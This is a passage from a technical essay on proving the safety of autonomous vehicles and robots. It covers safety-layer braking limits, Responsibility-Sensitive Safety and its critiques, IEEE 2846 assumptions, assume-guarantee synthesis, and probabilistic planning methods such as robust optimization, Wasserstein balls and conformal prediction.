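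Their main layer is Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The safety layer uses a geometric algorithm on data from lidar, a laser range scanner. This algorithm is simple enough to have a provable limit. It always detects an obstacle y metres high at a distance of x metres if

$$y\ge 0.037x-0.034.$$

For the back of a saloon car, which they take as 0.75 m high, that gives 21.2 m. Subtracting a safety margin of 0.1 m leaves a stopping distance D of 21.1 m. With braking at a = 7.5 m/s² and a computing delay of L = 0.01 s, the highest safe speed is

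$$v=-aL+\sqrt{(aL)^2+2aD}\approx 17.7\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 64 km/h. The limit falls in bad weather, because lidar sees less far. Their rule of thumb cuts the speed to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. If the air becomes too thick even for that, the safety layer can abandon the journey and direct the car to a safe stopping place.

They tested the design in a simulator with a stationary vehicle in the car's path, running each combination of eight starting speeds and ten distances ten times. They imitated the fault by making the safety layer respond as though Apollo had missed the obstacle. They left out runs in which the car became unstable and went off the road, mostly at high speeds. At starting speeds below the limit, the results matched those of a car that began braking at the first instant, which is the best any braking fallback could do. Above the limit, the car sometimes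 still stopped in time, but this was not guaranteed. The car could still get past the obstacle when there was no fault, but injecting the fault always ended the attempt.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that Apollo fails to detect. If Apollo sees an obstacle and then steers badly, the safety layer doesn't intervene. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes until Apollo detects the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal, because the layer can't judge whether swerving into other traffic would be worse. They also exclude fake lidar signals, so the security argument doesn't cover an attacker who can deceive the sensor.

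*Certified control*, a paper on a rival architecture of that name, goes further and argues that the classic safety controller is insufficient for autonomous vehicles. In that architecture, a small checker tests each action the main software proposes against the sensor data. Bansal and colleagues concede that it has one advantage in that it steps in only when a fault affects the proposed action.

### Worst only within a model

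The obvious objection is that limits set by physics or law are already assumptions about the environment, so the "worst case" is only the worst in somebody's model. An early paper on the method concedes this. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, guarantee safety "with respect to the modeled uncertainties and behaviors". Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write the requirement for an emergency braking system EB as

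$$EB(S)\subseteq S,$$

where S is the set of known safe states, so that braking from a state in S always leads to another state in S. They doubt that anyone can list S fully in an open environment, which contains conditions nobody has thought of and changes after the design is finished.

Some limits that look physical are estimates of behaviour. The road tests and the earlier framework, both of which Pek and Althoff worked on, cap a pedestrian's acceleration at 0.6 m/s². A pedestrian accelerating at that limit from a standstill covers 1.2 m in two seconds, while one who bolts at 3 m/s² covers 6 m.

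Defenders reply that the limits are few, explicit and checkable. For example, Bansal and colleagues assume a computing delay of 0.01 s when they calculate a safe speed, but their own timings put the worst case at about 0.048 s for obstacle detection and fault handling together. Using that figure lowers the safe speed from 17.7 to 17.4 m/s. Anyone who reads the paper can find the discrepancy and calculate that its effect is small.

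A car can also check some assumptions as it drives. When a road user breaks a traffic rule, Pek and colleagues' software stops assuming that this person obeys it and predicts a wider range of movement for them. This corrects the next prediction but doesn't restore the guarantee. The previous plan was safe only against movements inside the old occupancy sets, and if an oncoming driver has crossed into the car's lane, the car may be unable to avoid a collision. Pek and Althoff answer that one could then prove that somebody else broke the law. Their answer changes P from "has no collision" to "has no collision that is its own fault".

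Manheim takes the same position in his essay. His proof applies if other drivers obey the law, no pedestrian jumps out where the car can't avoid them, and the sensors fail only at a known low rate. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich replied that safety in an open world can't be proved, because the system would need a perfect measure of its own ignorance. Manheim agreed with this in general but denied that it rules out the narrower aim of building cars that do not cause accidents. He added "Modulo Assumptions" to the essay's title at Dietterich's suggestion.

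Dietterich also proposed measuring progress by how far engineers can shrink the assumptions. Making fewer assumptions can lead to more false alarms. On the commuter drive in Munich, 33 of the 54 false alarms arose because the software did not assume that other drivers would give way. Adding that assumption would remove most of the false alarms, but the guarantee would no longer cover drivers who fail to give way.

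## Guarantees under stated assumptions

Whether to assume that other drivers will give way is one of many such choices, and some engineers build the whole claim around them. Their guarantees have the form "if the environment satisfies A, the system guarantees G", or in symbols

$$A \Rightarrow G.$$

The environment set E then contains exactly the environments in which A holds. By choosing A, the designer of an autonomous car decides both how safe and how useful it is. If the designer assumes that the vehicle ahead will never brake, the car can follow it bumper to bumper, but the guarantee no longer applies once that vehicle brakes, as it would at a red light. The guarantee almost always applies if the designer instead assumes that the vehicle ahead may stop dead at any moment, but the car then leaves such long gaps that other drivers will keep filling them.

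### Never causing an accident

The best-known guarantee of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They first rule out any promise that a car will never be in an accident because, as Weast also argues, a boxed-in car can't escape its neighbours. Cars get boxed in on every motorway with more than two lanes, so forbidding it would amount to "staying in the parking lot".

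Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to ensure that a self-driving car is never part of the cause of an accident and is careful enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. This standard comes from tort law, the law on compensating people for harm, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could hurt others. Human drivers could not drive at all if they had to allow for the extreme worst case, so they make reasonable assumptions about each other. RSS puts such assumptions into formulas.

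Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want these rules to be sound, useful and efficiently verifiable. Sound rules match the way people interpret the duty of care. For soundness, they also want to prove that no accidents would happen if everybody followed the rules, a state they call utopia. Useful rules let a car drive with some agility. A rule that the car must never affect anyone else's motion would not be useful, because the car would hold up traffic while it waited for a gap large enough to change lanes without making anyone adjust. Rules are efficiently verifiable if someone can prove that a car obeys them without tracing every distant consequence of every manoeuvre.

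An unused car would pass on soundness and verification, so usefulness is the demand that excludes it.

RSS formalises five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give, should take care where visibility is poor, and should avoid any accident they can without causing another.

### The following distance

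In a single lane, the rule against hitting anyone from behind becomes a formula for the gap to the car ahead. The gap has to be long enough for the worst case that A allows:

1. The car ahead, travelling at speed $v_f$, brakes at $b_{\text{lead}}$, the hardest braking that A allows, and stops after $v_f^2/2b_{\text{lead}}$ metres.
2. The following car, travelling at $v_r$, needs ρ seconds to respond. At worst, it is accelerating at a during that time, so it covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2$ and reaches the speed $v_r+a\rho$.
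3. It then brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$, the weakest braking that A allows for it, and covers another $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b_{\text{own}}$ metres.

The gap must be at least the follower's total distance minus the leader's:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}\right]_+,$$

where the brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

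Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 3 m/s², $b_{\text{own}}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\text{lead}}$ = 8 m/s². The follower covers 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 = 87.6 m and the leader 25 m, so the gap must be about 63 m. The table shows how the required gap changes with A. The last column gives the number of 4.5 m cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if they all kept that gap.

| Assumptions | Required gap | Cars per hour |
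|---|---|---|
| As above | 63 m | 1,070 |
| Lead car may brake at 10 m/s² | 68 m | 1,000 |
| Lead car may stop dead | 88 m | 780 |
| Own car brakes at only 1 m/s², on ice | 261 m | 270 |
| Both cars brake at only 1 m/s² | 86 m | 800 |
| Own car responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m | 2,540 |

A two-second gap, a common rule of thumb, would be 40 m at this speed. The robotic car has to stay much further back than that under the first set of assumptions, but could follow more closely with quick reactions and good brakes. The gap is as long as 261 m when the robotic car is on ice while the car ahead still has full grip, which could happen if the ice is patchy.

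The formula covers one emergency. To cover a whole drive, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is shorter than $d_{\min}$, and define a proper response. During the response time, the car may accelerate at no more than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is unsafe. Their proof is by induction, starting from a car that has not yet set off and so has not hit anyone from behind. Each dangerous period begins when the gap is still just long enough, so the proper response ends it without a collision. The car therefore never hits the car ahead, provided that car never brakes harder than $b_{\text{lead}}$ and never rolls backwards.

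The car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit, which requires little computation. This works only because of how RSS assigns duties. If a driver also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

### When roads and brakes vary

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a detailed critique of this formula, reports a gap in the formula itself. It compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. If the follower has better brakes, it can hit the leader partway through the manoeuvre even though its calculated stopping point lies safely behind the leader's. Intel, which owned Mobileye and employed Weast, paid for the critique.

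Suppose the leader in the example can brake at only 2 m/s², while the follower still brakes at 4. The follower gains 2.5 m during its response time and is then 5 m/s faster than the leader. It gains another 6.25 m before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of nearly 9 m. But the formula gives a negative number, so a gap of zero would count as safe. The original proof assumes that the follower brakes more weakly than the leader, but the statement of the formula omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for followers that brake harder than the leader.

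A larger difficulty is that nobody knows the braking values exactly. How hard a car can brake depends on the grip between tyres and road, written as a coefficient μ, and on the slope. For a car going down a slope of angle θ, the physics they describe gives

$$b=g(\mu\cos\theta-\sin\theta),$$

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². On level ice with μ = 0.1, this is about the 1 m/s² used in the table. On a downhill gradient of one in ten it is zero, so the car can't stop and no following distance is long enough.

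Cornering uses grip that the car would need for braking. Wet or overheated brakes reduce the following car's braking ability, while better tyres or brakes fitted after purchase let the car ahead stop faster. Koopman and colleagues point out that because the friction coefficient μ can exceed 1 for some materials, a rigorous proof can't set an upper bound on it without also restricting which tyres people fit.

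Some events break the assumptions. For example, a boulder could fall onto the road and stop the car ahead faster than any brakes could, or the car ahead could swerve aside and reveal a much slower one close by. In the most elaborate example, two cars descend into an icy valley a long way apart. The first slides through the bottom and up the far side, then slides back down and hits the second.

To show how much the assumptions matter, Koopman and colleagues calculate the gap for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. If the following car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the lead car at no more than 1 g, the gap is about 41 m. If the following car may brake at only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 m. Across all their combinations, the gap ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m. The longest gap is for their open-ended category of lead cars that brake at 1 g or more, and it matches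 the gap for a lead car that stops instantly.

A car that always kept the longest gap would be safe against everything in the table, but other road users would not tolerate that gap on a warm summer day. The paper proposes dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, called micro-ODDs, such as flat dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph. The car uses the RSS gap for its current micro-ODD and can switch to another in advance. Near freezing point, it would switch to a micro-ODD that allows for ice before it reached a bridge. If a ball rolled into the street, it would switch to one that allows for a child running after it.

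The guarantee applies only if the car has picked the right micro-ODD, which it does by estimating probabilities from weather, maps and sensors. The paper deliberately keeps probabilities out of the formula, because a limit that holds only most of the time would weaken the proof without anyone noticing. It leaves the mathematics of switching between micro-ODDs to future work, which would have to handle an ice patch that the car discovers only while braking.

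*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that every controller that stays within the limits of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids collisions in a mathematical model of driving. Relying on this guarantee in a real car still requires detecting, while the car is driving, whether the proof applies.

### Who decides what is foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers in the formula, because these numbers determine what drivers, human or robotic, may expect of one another. Weast recalls in IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles* that Mobileye offered RSS to the industry as a starting point for agreement. In April 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard on the assumptions that any such model must consider, whether or not it uses RSS.

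The standard concerns "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". IEEE (2022), an overview from three months before the standard was published, covers seven driving situations and gives examples of behaviour that designers must assume is limited.

| Situation | Behaviour of others that needs a limit |
|---|---|
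| Driving behind someone | How hard they brake |
| Driving next to someone | How fast they move or accelerate sideways, and how slowly they react |
| Driving between two road users | How hard the one behind accelerates, how weakly it brakes and how slowly it reacts |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing | How fast they move, how sharply they turn and how slowly they react |
| Oncoming traffic | How hard it accelerates, how weakly it brakes and how far it drifts within its lane |
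| Junction with a clear view | How hard or weakly others brake, how sharply they turn and how slowly they react |
| Junction with a blocked view | How hard possible hidden road users brake or accelerate, and how sharply they turn |

The standard requires a limit on, for example, the braking of the car ahead, but does not set the value. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard covers only a minimum set of assumptions about motion and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. The standard also does not specify how a car's operational design domain should affect the assumptions.

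In early 2022, IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. A German rule allows designers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives the 68 m in the earlier table. A United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems treats any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

Published measurements allow a wide choice of assumed maximum pedestrian speed. IEEE lists maximum speeds from the research literature ranging from 1.8 m/s for people walking to 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker. The car in the earlier example needed 1.56 s to stop short of the pedestrian's line or get clear of it. It could pass a pedestrian 2.8 m away if the assumed maximum were 1.8 m/s, but the pedestrian would have to be at least 19 m away if it were 12.4 m/s.

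Limits taken from ordinary traffic can also be far too low. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) filled in the standard's limits with the highest value observed in each situation, using nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of one car following another, the car in front never braked harder than about 2.0 m/s². They offer such values to designers as limits on foreseeable behaviour, but this one shows only that nobody had to brake hard during the recording. A limit has to cover emergencies, which are rare in three hours of video. For two cars at 20 m/s, a limit of 2 m/s² allows the gap of nearly 9 m worked out above, but if the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap needs to be 63 m. The campus has a speed limit of 50 km/h, so 20 m/s goes beyond the data, but the same problem arises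 at lower speeds.

The later documents fill some of these gaps. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice, covers how to choose the values, update them as a situation develops and validate them (IEEE, 2024). An amendment to the standard, 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user. According to IEEE (2026), the approved draft came out in May 2026, with the formal version due that summer. The working group has eight voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attend as observers, so the companies that have to keep to the limits have the most say in how the standard describes them.

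The IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, states that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A car can therefore make every assumption on the list and still hit a cyclist that its cameras did not detect.

### Winning by breaking the assumption

A statement of the form A ⇒ G is true whenever A is false. If the system can influence whether A holds, it can meet its specification by making A fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises the club's owners a win provided no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

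Programs that generate controllers from specifications do this. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of six cells in two rows of three. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and on the right, so the only way between the rows is through the middle. The robot starts at the lower right and must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners forever. A moving obstacle starts at the lower left, and if it stayed in the middle forever, the robot could not do its task. The designer therefore assumes that the obstacle is another robot that must keep returning to the lower left and upper right corners.

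They gave this problem to slugs, an existing synthesis program. In its solution, the robot waits until the obstacle has moved up through the middle, then enters the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can never return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the robot has met its specification. If the obstacle is slow to leave at the start, the robot stays in the middle passage instead, with the same result.

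A robot can end up standing still even though its guarantee covers only environments that meet a stated assumption. The designer added the assumption to make the task possible, but it also allowed a program that doesn't do the task.

Majumdar and colleagues add a condition they call non-conflictingness, which requires that at every point the game can reach, the environment still has some way to satisfy its assumptions. A robot that parks in the obstacle's corner violates this condition at once. With this condition, their program finds the strategy the designer wanted. The robot waits for the obstacle to go up, follows it into the middle, lets it reach the upper right corner, and then goes to the upper left. Both then return to the lower row in the same way.

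The condition complicates the algorithm somewhat, requiring four nested loops instead of three, but the running time still grows with the square of the size of the game. The algorithm applies to a common class of specifications, in which every requirement is either that something must never happen or that something must keep happening. The designer can't add the condition to the specification as another requirement, because it concerns what could still happen, which can't be determined from a single run. If blocking the obstacle were the only way to win, the algorithm would report that no acceptable strategy exists. The robot still depends on how the obstacle behaves. If the obstacle stops in the middle passage for good, the robot waits forever, as Schmuck and Majumdar's robot does at the closed office door.

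The counterpart to this condition in RSS is the rule against reckless cutting in. Suppose the only guarantee were that nobody would hit a car from behind if the driver behind kept a safe distance. Without the rule, the car could cut in so sharply that the driver behind had no safe distance left to keep, and the guarantee would still be true.

### When an assumption partly fails

A system can also exploit a failed assumption when it did not cause the failure. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 arrive, the assumption A is false, so the plain statement A ⇒ G is true whatever the system does next, and a generated controller might stop serving planes entirely. A sensible controller would respond a little more slowly or turn away the extra plane.

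They propose four goals. A system should be correct when A holds, do as well as it can when A fails, keep trying when it can't force success, and let or help the environment satisfy A. The table shows how they assess the main approaches.

| Approach | Correct when A holds | Does well when A fails | Keeps trying | Helps A to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A ⇒ G | yes | no | no | no |
| Tolerating a limited number of breaches | yes | partly | no | no |
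| Limiting the damage from each breach | yes | yes | no | no |
| Best-effort strategies | yes | no | yes | no |
| Handing over to a human | partly | no | yes | no |
| Designing both sides to respect each other's duties | yes | no | no | yes |
| Assuming that others pursue their own goals rationally | no | partly | partly | yes |

None of them meets all four goals, and Bloem and colleagues doubt that a single perfect solution exists. (Their survey also covers programs that calculate an assumption strong enough to make an impossible task possible.)

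One way to tolerate breaches is k-resilience. A k-resilient system keeps its full guarantee as long as no more than k breaches occur between trouble-free periods, and each such period is long enough for the system to recover. This enlarges E to include some environments that break the original assumption, but the guarantee does not cover environments with more breaches.

Limiting the damage means ensuring that small breaches of A cause only small breaches of G. Suppose a system must grant every request from two users but never both at once, and A is that the users never ask simultaneously. If they do so once, the system can ignore them both forever without violating the plain guarantee. A better design refuses one of the two requests and then carries on, so each breach of A causes at most one breach of G. This method requires counting breaches, which is impossible for a requirement without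 a deadline.

The following-distance example has a partial guarantee of this kind, although nobody designed it in. Suppose the car keeps its 63 m gap, which allows for a leader that brakes at 8 m/s², and the leader actually brakes at 10 m/s². The leader stops in 5 m less than expected. In the worst case, the follower reaches it with 5 m of braking still to do and hits it at √(2 × 4 × 5), or about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). If the leader stops dead, the follower is 25 m short of the distance it needs, and the impact speed is about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The harm therefore grows with the size of the breach. A follower that is not accelerating and can brake at 8 m/s² stops within 45 m and hits nothing in either case, because its spare braking power makes up for the broken assumption. A maker could give buyers more information by publishing these impact speeds alongside the guarantee.

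### Do assumptions only move the blame?

In RSS, a driver who fails to make the proper response is responsible for the resulting collision. For example, when two cars meet head-on in the same lane, the gap between them counts as safe if both could brake to a stop in time, and under RSS the driver on the wrong side must brake harder. If that driver doesn't brake at all, the cars may collide and the other car's passengers may be injured. The other car's guarantee still holds, because that car isn't responsible for the collision.

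A critic could say that the assumption protects only the manufacturer. Whoever writes A also decides which collisions do not count against the car. A manufacturer that used the 2 m/s² from the Aachen campus as its limit could blame almost any driver who braked hard for a child and was hit from behind by its car.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly answer the charge that RSS merely shifts blame. Their fifth rule requires a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another, whoever is at fault. Their utopia result also shows that no accident happens on a single lane if all drivers keep to the assumptions and respond properly, and they claim the same for more complicated roads. Within the model, every collision therefore involves at least one driver who broke a rule. Foreseeable behaviour also includes some illegal behaviour. IEEE's situations include pedestrians who cross against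 the signal and vehicles that ignore a red light, and a car has to allow for both. The maker still has to make some assumptions, because otherwise the car could never leave the parking lot.

These replies show that a well-chosen A does more than shift blame, but they don't show how much harm it prevents. Utopia requires every driver to follow the rules, and on real roads many don't. The fifth rule applies even after the assumptions have failed, but the proof then no longer shows that the car can avoid the accident. Small children can't be expected to stay within any assumed limits. The objection is therefore strongest where makers choose their own limits, as IEEE 2846 largely lets them do, and weaker where a regulator sets them after considering the injuries each choice would allow. For example, raising the assumed braking of the car ahead from 8 to 10 m/s² adds 5 m to the gap at 20 m/s and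 about 11 m at 30 m/s. Whether the extra safety is worth the lost road space depends on how often drivers brake that hard.

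## Claims over probabilities and limited uncertainty

A third kind of claim includes a frequency in the guarantee itself. For example, a maker can claim that a car finishes at least 99.99% of its trips without a collision. This claim can be true even if some rare event would make the car crash. The maker still has to say which trips the claim covers, as with any other guarantee.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) writes a claim about a learned model as D, M ⊨ P, where D is the data, including unseen data, M is the model and P is the property. D can be a probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of each possible input. Conventional verification aims to prove a property for all inputs. Wing argues that the equivalent for learned models, a proof for all distributions, is undesirable because a learned model is meant to work only for distributions that occur in the real world.

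A proof for all distributions would also bring back the argument for inaction. For every environment, however unlikely, there is a distribution under which that environment occurs every time. A guarantee over all distributions is therefore a guarantee over every environment. A guarantee for one exact distribution has the opposite weakness, since it lapses if the real frequencies differ even slightly. A useful claim needs a class $\mathcal{D}$ of distributions somewhere in between:

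$$\text{for every distribution } D \text{ in } \mathcal{D},\quad \Pr_{e\sim D}[\,S \text{ has } P \text{ in } e\,]\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where δ is the failure rate that the maker accepts.

Wing leaves open how to choose the class, which depends partly on the task. Software that spots cars on the road should recognise a car with a dented side, but software that inspects new cars at the factory should distinguish it from an undamaged one. She also sees a risk of circular reasoning, because the assumptions needed to describe unseen data may be the same ones that went into building the model. She suggests checking the description with separate statistical tests, or starting with one simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it.

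### Limiting how much goes wrong at once

One way to choose a middle course comes from robust optimization, the study of plans that still work when some of the numbers in them are wrong. Suppose a plan consists of quantities $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that must satisfy $\sum_j a_jx_j\le b$, and each $a_j$ may differ from its expected value $\bar a_j$ by up to $\hat a_j$. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed planning as if every number were at its worst at the same time:

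$$\sum_j \bar a_jx_j+\sum_j \hat a_j|x_j|\ \le\ b.$$

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced this with an uncertainty budget Γ. The plan has to work when any Γ of the numbers are at their worst together:

$$\sum_j \bar a_jx_j+\max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\ \sum_{j\in S}\hat a_j|x_j|\ \le\ b.$$

With Γ = 0 the planner ignores uncertainty, and with Γ = n the formula is Soyster's. If no more than Γ numbers go wrong, the plan is certain to work. If more go wrong, it may still work, because some errors help. For numbers that vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, Bertsimas and Sim prove that

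$$\Pr(\text{the plan fails})\ \le\ e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}.$$

Γ only has to grow with the square root of n to keep this bound at a given level. One of their examples is the problem of choosing which of 200 items to pack under a weight limit when each item's weight is uncertain by up to 10%. Soyster's full protection reduces the value of the load by 5.5%. A budget of about 37 reduces it by only 1.5%, and the chance of overloading is then at most 0.57%, by a sharper version of their bound.

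The same idea works for a delivery robot in this constructed example. The robot crosses ten road segments, each of which takes 5 minutes, or 10 with a delay. The customer's deadline is 80 minutes, and the company has told the robot never to accept a job it might deliver late. In the full worst case, every segment is delayed and the trip takes 100 minutes, so the robot would never be late because it would refuse every such job.

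With k delays the trip takes 50 + 5k minutes, so the robot meets the deadline if there are at most six. Suppose each segment has a 0.2 probability of delay, independently of the others. The probability of missing the deadline is then

$$\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{10-k}\approx 0.00086,$$

or about 0.09%, which is one late delivery in roughly 1,160. (Bertsimas and Sim's general bound does not apply, because these delays are not symmetric.)

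| Delays the robot allows for | Longest trip it plans for | Chance of more delays than that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 min | 89% |
| 2 | 60 min | 32% |
| 4 | 70 min | 3.3% |
| 6 | 80 min | 0.09% |
| 8 | 90 min | 0.0004% |
| 10 | 100 min | none |

### When delays share a cause

The 0.09% figure holds only if the delays are independent, but one event can delay all ten segments at once. A flood or a marathon can do this, and so can a power cut like the one that delayed driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025. In every row of the next table, each segment still has a delay on 20% of trips, so a company that recorded each segment separately could not tell the rows apart.

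| How the delays arise | Late deliveries |
|---|---|
| Independently on each segment | 0.09% |
| One event delays all ten on 1% of trips, and other delays are independent | 1.1% |
| All ten segments always have delays together | 20% |

In the last row, the robot is still on time whenever there are at most six delays, and only the probability attached to that budget of six was wrong. The company can therefore keep the guarantee if it states the budget as an assumption, but it no longer knows how often the assumption holds.

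Parts of a robot's software can have related errors too. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (2026) simulates a robot whose modules can each have a correct error rate while their errors are correlated. At the strictest of three risk thresholds and a correlation of 0.9, a planner that assumed independence had 12.3 collisions per 10,000 trials, compared with 1.7 for a planner that knew the true relationship. With a correlation of −0.9, the same assumption made the robot too cautious, and it stood still for an average of 14.9 steps when 8.5 would have been enough. A more cautious bound cut the collisions in the first case to 0.7 but raised the stationary steps in the second to 19.1.

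### Chance constraints

A chance constraint is a requirement that a plan x be safe with at least a chosen probability under a given distribution D:

$$\Pr_{w\sim D}[\,x \text{ is safe when } w \text{ happens}\,]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

It guarantees this as long as D is correct. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) notes that classical planners of this kind assume the robot has linear dynamics and Gaussian (bell-curve) errors.

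The bell curve matters a great deal. Suppose a robot estimates how far to the side a pedestrian is, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 m. If the errors follow a bell curve, a margin of 1.2 m keeps the chance of contact below 1%, and 2.4 m keeps it below one in a million. If the robot's designers know σ but not the shape of the distribution, the margin has to be

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}},$$

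which is 5 m for a 1% limit and 500 m for one in a million. A robot that kept 500 m away from every pedestrian would be no use in a town. The assumed shape makes a small difference for common events and almost all the difference for rare ones, for which designers have the least data.

A planner's stated probabilities can also be too high or too low. According to *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), several studies have found that robots collide much less often than their planners' limits allow. Such robots are too cautious, and in extreme cases they freeze. If a planner underestimates the risk, its robot collides more often than the limit allows.

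The same paper warns of "probability dilution", in which more uncertainty makes a plan look safer. Suppose a robot's best estimate puts an obstacle in the middle of its two-metre-wide lane. If the standard deviation is 1 m, the probability that the obstacle is in the lane is 68%. If a poor sensor raises the standard deviation to 100 m, the probability falls to 0.8%, and a planner that accepts probabilities up to 1% keeps driving.

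### A ball of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization protects a plan against errors in D. The planner starts from the distribution in its data, $\hat D$, and requires the plan to be safe enough under every distribution Q close to it:

$$\Pr_{w\sim Q}[\,x\text{ is safe}\,]\ge 1-\delta\quad\text{for every } Q \text{ with } W(Q,\hat D)\le\varepsilon.$$

These distributions form a ball of radius ε around the data. W is usually the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution were a heap of sand, W would be the average distance the sand has to move to reshape one heap into the other under the best possible plan. The planner relies entirely on the data when the radius is zero, and is back to planning for the worst case when the radius is large enough for the ball to contain every distribution.

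For the delivery robot, W can be measured in minutes of trip time. Making the on-time trips closest to the deadline late first gives the worst distribution in the ball, because those trips need the least change. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), which plans robot motion in this way, uses the same shortcut. Its program sorts data points by distance from a given region and moves the nearest ones there until it has used up the radius. If the delays in the data are independent, the results are as follows.

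| Radius of the ball | Highest chance of a late delivery in the ball |
|---|---|
| 0 min | 0.09% |
| 0.1 min | 1.4% |
| 1 min | 8% |
| 5 min | 29% |
| 12.4 min | 59% |

A company that accepts 5% late deliveries would let the robot take the job with a radius of 0.1 minutes but not with a radius of 1 minute. The last row gives the smallest radius at which the ball includes the case where all ten delays always come together. In that case 20% of deliveries are late, but the ball also contains distributions in which 59% are late, and the robot has to plan for those as well. Because a ball protects against every kind of error of a given size, using one to guard against a single known danger, such as a power cut, makes the robot more cautious than that danger requires.

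*Learn-To-Propagate* sets the radius from independent samples so that the true distribution lies in the ball with high probability. As samples accumulate, the ball shrinks towards a single distribution. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* cites this as an advantage over sets that fix only the average and spread, which stay large however much data is collected. But the ball can shrink slowly. Halving the radius takes about four times as much data for a single quantity such as total trip time, and roughly a thousand times as much for the delays on ten segments together. The samples also have to be independent, and fifty deliveries during one storm provide little evidence about how often storms happen.

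In simulations reported in *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (2025), a planner of this type avoided an obstacle even after the obstacle's behaviour changed. The distributionally robust constraint contributed the most to the planner's computing time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Guo and colleagues use to size their uncertainty regions, needs no model of the distribution at all. It works in three steps:

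1. Collect n past errors, such as the distances between where the program expected pedestrians to be one second later and where they were.
2. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest as the radius q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. Draw a circle of radius q around each new prediction.

The pedestrian will then be inside the circle with probability at least 1 − α. For example, with 99 past errors and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest. The proof assumes only that the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds for bad predictors as well as good ones, but a bad predictor produces bigger circles, which make the robot more hesitant.

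The guarantee covers one prediction at a time. *Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) applies the method to a simulated robot that balances on a ball and plans 25 steps ahead. With a 10% chance of a miss at each step, every plan could contain a miss and the guarantee would still hold. To guarantee a 90% chance that all 25 predictions in a plan are correct, the designers would have to set α to 0.4% at each step, which makes the circles larger.

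Vu and Nguyen recorded 4,000 sets of errors from 200 simulated obstacle tracks. The radius for α = 10% grew from 1.7 cm for the present moment to 18 cm at one second ahead and 61 cm at 2.5 seconds. They also ran 30 random scenes with two obstacles each. A planner that predicted straight-line motion for the obstacles collided in seven scenes. With the conformal circles added, it collided in none but took wider detours. Its closest approach in the median run was 28 cm, compared with 13 cm for a planner given the obstacles' future paths.

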